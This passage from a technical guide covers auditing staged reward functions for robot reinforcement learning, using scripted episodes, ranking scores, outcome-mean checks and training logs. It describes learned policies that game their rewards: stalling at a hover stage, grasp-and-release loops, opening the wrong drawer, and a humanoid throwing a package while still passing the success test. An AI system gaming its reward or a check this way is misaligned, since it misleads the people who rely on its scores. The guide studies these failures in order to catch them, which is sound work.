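None of the main experiments in these eight papers continues training long after success levels off to check whether the model's score keeps rising while real success falls. Event2Reward's longest runs had 1.2 million simulated steps, and its real robots trained for 30 minutes. SARM2 was corrected once, then stayed fixed for three rounds of improvement. In both studies, except on Event2Reward's three insertion tasks, the policies learned adjustments to a robot model that could already do part of the task, which makes strange behaviour less likely. STDR is the best test of a fixed model so far because its agents trained from scratch, often for one to two million steps, though only in simulation.

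The studies also don't compare the models on equal terms. SARM and Grana mainly learn from recorded attempts, while STDR and RoboLongR train policies by trial and error, with different tasks and learning algorithms. The model best at choosing which demonstrations to copy could still be easy for a policy to exploit when used as a live reward. To test this, researchers would have to freeze several of these models, train the same policy against each for much longer, and measure actual task success separately throughout.

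## Testing a staged reward before and during training

A designer can find many of the faults described so far without training a policy. A reward function gives a number for any sequence of states, so the designer can script a few episodes, run the reward code on them and check whether the returns rank them as people would. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this comparison "the most powerful method I'm aware of" for finding misalignment. For nine published driving rewards, Knox compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats such a mismatch as proof of a fault in the reward.

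### Five episodes to script

For the can and the bin, five episodes cover most of the known failures:

- an honest completion;
- an arm that does everything up to hovering over the bin, then holds the can there until time runs out;
- a loop of grasping and releasing;
- a push that gets the can into the bin without a grasp;
- a drop followed by a recovery.

A simple controller or a person steering the simulated arm can produce the five test episodes. Either one should control the arm with the same actions that the policy will have, which also checks that the task is possible. All five episodes should start from the same scene, because potential-based shaping can change their ranking if the starting scenes differ. If the program saves the full simulator state at every step, testing each new version of the reward takes only seconds. A reward with latched flags has to process each episode from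 its first step.

The designer first plots the reward at each step of the honest episode. The reward should satisfy the ordering condition and shouldn't drop when the gripper lets go. The arm will get no guidance wherever the plot has a long flat stretch. The designer then compares the returns of all five episodes. The honest episode should have the highest return, unless a shortcut that beats it is acceptable.

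### The audit worked through

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and, for simplicity, the arm earns each stage's highest value in robosuite's PickPlace at every step of that stage: 0.1 for reaching, 0.35 for grasping, 0.5 for lifting, 0.7 for hovering and 1.0 for a can in the bin. In one episode, the arm places the can in the bin, spending 20, 10, 10, 10 and 50 steps in the five stages. In another, it does the same until the hover, then keeps hovering for the last 60 steps.

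| Stage | Maximum, honest | Maximum, holding | Sum, honest | Sum, holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 |
| Grasp | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 | 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 | 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 | 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 |
| Lift | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| Hover | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 60 × 0.7 = 42 | 10 × 1.65 = 16.5 | 60 × 1.65 = 99 |
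| In the bin | 50 × 1 = 50 | 0 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 0 |
| Return | 67.5 | 52.5 | 82.5 | 115 |

The maximum passes this comparison. The sum fails it, because success replaces 1.65 per step with 1.0.

The next table adds the other three episodes and two more rules that treat each value as an entry bonus. In the loop, the arm reaches for 20 steps, then goes through eight cycles of 5 steps holding the can and 5 steps with its fingers open. In the push, the can falls into the bin at step 41. In the last episode, the arm drops the can after lifting it, takes 10 steps to get back into position and then repeats the remaining stages, leaving 20 steps with the can in the bin. The gripper stays close enough to the can for the reach indicator to remain true.

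| Episode | Maximum | Sum | Entry bonuses | Latched entry bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest completion | 67.5 | 82.5 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| Holding at the hover | 52.5 | 115 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Eight grasp-and-release loops | 20 | 24 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Push into the bin | 64 | 64 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Drop and recovery | 47 | 67.5 | 3.5 | 2.65 |

With plain entry bonuses, the loop earns 2.9, compared with 2.65 for the episode that does the task as intended. An episode with a single drop and recovery earns more than either. Latching the bonuses reduces the loop's reward to 0.45.

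The push scores nearly as high as the honest episode under the maximum, and it would score higher if the can reached the bin within 36 steps. Pushing may be fine for a can, but if the task is meant to test grasping, the success test should require a grasp.

The maximum also gives more for holding the can than for dropping it and recovering, because the episode is short. With 20 more steps, recovering would earn 67 and holding would earn 66.5.

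Discounting can change the verdict, so the audit should use the discount factor planned for training. Suppose γ = 0.99 and each entry bonus arrives at the first step of its stage. The two returns become

honest: 0.1 + 0.35γ²⁰ + 0.5γ³⁰ + 0.7γ⁴⁰ + γ⁵⁰ = 1.83

loop: 0.1 + 0.35(γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … + γ⁹⁰) = 1.75

The honest episode now earns more than the looping one, but its lead depends on how fast the arm loops. If the arm can complete a loop in 8 steps instead of 10, it fits in ten loops and earns 2.15. The script should therefore loop as fast as the gripper can move.

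The audit should also end episodes the same way training will. If success ended the episode, the honest return under the maximum would fall from 67.5 to 18.5, below the 52.5 for holding, which is another case of the income inequality.

Comparing average rewards per step can hide that failure. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such averages to screen reward code written by a language model. The system calls a reward order-preserving if every successful episode scores higher than every failed one, and skips training if too many pairs are in the wrong order. It divides by episode length so that long failures don't outscore short successes. But the learner maximises the total reward. Suppose success gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The successful episode then averages 0.54 per step over 51 steps, while holding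 averages 0.525 over 100 steps. The reward passes the check, even though holding earns a total of 52.5 and success only 27.5.

### Scoring the whole ranking

With more than a handful of episodes, a single score helps to compare versions of a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

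P is the number of pairs of episodes that the reward and a person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a person ranks the honest episode first, then the recovery, then holding, then the loop, and leaves out the push because its place depends on the task. The latched bonuses score 0.91, the maximum 0.67, the sum 0.33 and the plain entry bonuses 0. But the score counts every pair equally, however serious the mistake. The maximum makes one mistake, which disappears in a longer episode. A reward that made only the mistake of ranking the drop above the honest episode would also score 0.67, but it could teach the arm to drop the can.

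With access to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, 11 practitioners in one study were 41% more likely to choose rewards that trained good policies. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. Both groups saw the returns for each pair of episodes, so this summary score itself seems to have helped. But the groups had only six and five people, and neither study involved manipulation.

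### Testing the policy's own failures

Scripted episodes contain only the failures that a designer has thought of, so a second test uses the failures that the policy already produces. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for this test, in experiments with rewards computed from camera images.

In one experiment, researchers trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of episodes in which the robot opened a different drawer and failed the task also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. A designer who logged only reward and success would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer.

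The explanation starts from a common form of training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of each episode is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the episode's reward and β the strength of the penalty. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if

mean reward for that outcome > mean reward over all episodes.

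In the drawer task, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all episodes. Both outcomes scored above the overall mean, so both became more common, mostly at the expense of failures in which the robot achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures increased even though they scored slightly lower than successes.

The check runs the initial policy, labels each outcome, scores the episodes with the candidate reward, and compares the mean scores of the outcomes. Each outcome should be compared only with the outcomes it can replace. In a stacking task, the policy tended to pick a cube by its position, so stacks of the wrong cube could replace correct stacks. The check flagged one of three cube arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

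The check's predictions were right in all nine studies, and the team made seven of them before training. The check needed 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The problem also occurred on a real Franka arm, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on completion.

Luo and colleagues tested this comparison on image-based rewards, but it should also work for a hand-written staged reward because it needs only outcomes and scores. The comparison is only a first approximation, because training can produce behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

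One repair for a reward that scores images is to put every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place, render the images again and score the new ones. In the flagged stacking arrangement, this raised success from 19% to 82%, and no stacks involved the wrong cube. For a hand-written reward, a simpler first repair is to name the object in the grasp test.

### What to log during training

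Training plots should show success separately from the reward, preferably with one curve for episodes that pass the success test at any point and another for those that pass it at the end. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) recorded both. With ManiSkill's hand-written rewards, an average of 81.5% of episodes passed at some point and 59.5% passed at the end, over four tasks. For standing a peg upright, the rates were 98% and 47%. An episode can pass that task's test while the gripper still holds the peg, so the 98% includes pegs that would fall over on release.

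For each stage, the program should also log the time spent in it, the number of entries per episode and the number of transitions to every other stage. These logs should use recomputed indicators even if the reward uses latched ones. A latched grasp indicator turns true at most once per episode, so its log would not show a loop of grasping and releasing.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | First repair to try |
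|---|---|---|
| More and more time in one intermediate stage, few exits, success flat or falling | Stalling | Compare the income from waiting with the income from finishing, then raise the later reward or let episodes continue after success |
| Many entries into one stage, each lasting several steps and followed by a return to the stage before | Reward cycle | Replace the entry bonus with a potential |
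| Direct transitions past a stage, or more entries into a later stage than an earlier one | Skipping | Watch the episodes; if the result is unacceptable, correct the indicator or success test that allowed it |
| Many entries lasting one or two steps, with the measured value close to its threshold | Flicker | Add hysteresis |

The gripper commands help distinguish a cycle from flicker. In a cycle, the policy opens and closes the fingers. With flicker, the grasp indicator changes while the command to close stays the same.

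Stalling can look like a failure to explore. If success was rising and then fell while the arm spent more time hovering, the arm has probably learned that waiting earns more reward than continuing. If success was zero throughout, the arm may never have discovered the next reward, and starting some episodes closer to the goal is the better first fix.

Averages can hide all of these patterns. An average of two grasps per episode could mean that every episode has two, or that nine in ten have one and the rest have eleven. A high success rate for a single stage can hide them too, as in the block-stacking loop, where 99% of grasps succeeded.

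Watching some episodes can reveal failures that even complete logs miss. Lee and colleagues compared their system with Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model revises reward code using only numerical results. A humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw a package it was instructed to push, and still passed the success test for delivery. Different failures can produce the same totals, so Lee and colleagues' system uses video to score each subtask separately.

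### The G1 bottle case

Classmethod's *Isaac Lab and PPO-Based Reinforcement Learning Project for Bottle Grasping and Lifting* (August 2026) describes a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to grasp and lift a bottle. The arm followed a fixed path, and the policy learned only small corrections to the finger joints. When the bottle's starting position varied by up to 1.5 cm in each horizontal direction, the mean reward reached about +0.91 near the end of training, but the success rate for lifting and holding the bottle was zero. The bottle left the workspace in about 13% of cases, and playback showed the hand pushing it or knocking it over.

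A different reward would probably not have fixed this, because the fingers couldn't correct for an arm that had gone to the wrong place. Trying to script an episode that did the task as intended, using only the policy's own actions, could have revealed the problem before training. The developer instead trained a separate policy to bring the arm close to the bottle, which succeeded in all 768 simulated episodes.

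That policy had succeeded only about 55–63% of the time in the training logs, because training adds random variation to its actions. Measuring its success therefore requires a separate test without that variation.

Step counts also showed that a movement meant to last 60 steps took about 29, because the program advanced its phase counter at every physics update and there were two updates per action. After the correction, the bottle moved about half as fast at the handover to the grasp. Starting times were random, so some training episodes began after the early phases. A transition log would show those phases as skipped, even though the policy had skipped nothing.

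### What an audit cannot catch

A reward can pass an audit and still be hard to learn from. For example, a reward for success alone ranks the episode that completes the task above those with holding, looping or dropping, but an untrained arm would almost never earn it.

The audit also cannot rule out an exploit that nobody has scripted. The best defence is to watch the failed episodes with the highest returns after each training run and add them to the set used in later audits. Sun and colleagues' system reuses episodes from earlier training in this way, so it has no episodes to test the first reward against.

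Repeatedly repairing a reward risks tuning it to one learning setup. In Knox's survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Experiments in a small grid world showed that the best reward for one learning setup can be poor for another. Designers should therefore repeat the whole audit on a repaired reward and ideally also test it with a second learning algorithm.

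The audit can't detect differences between the simulator and the robot, because both the reward and the success test use the simulator's state. In the sequel to the bottle project, Classmethod's *Unitree G1 Bottle Grasping and Lifting Reinforcement Learning Project with Isaac Lab* (2026), the combined system succeeded in 748 of 768 simulated episodes. On the real robot, the hand could grip a bottle holding about 600 ml, but the first lift barely raised it. The lift command was for the elbow to turn 0.059 radians, but it turned only 0.024. One finger of the real hand was also broken.

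The developer measured how far the arm missed its targets, adjusted the commands and asked for a higher lift. The robot then raised the bottle clear of the table but still couldn't put it down reliably.
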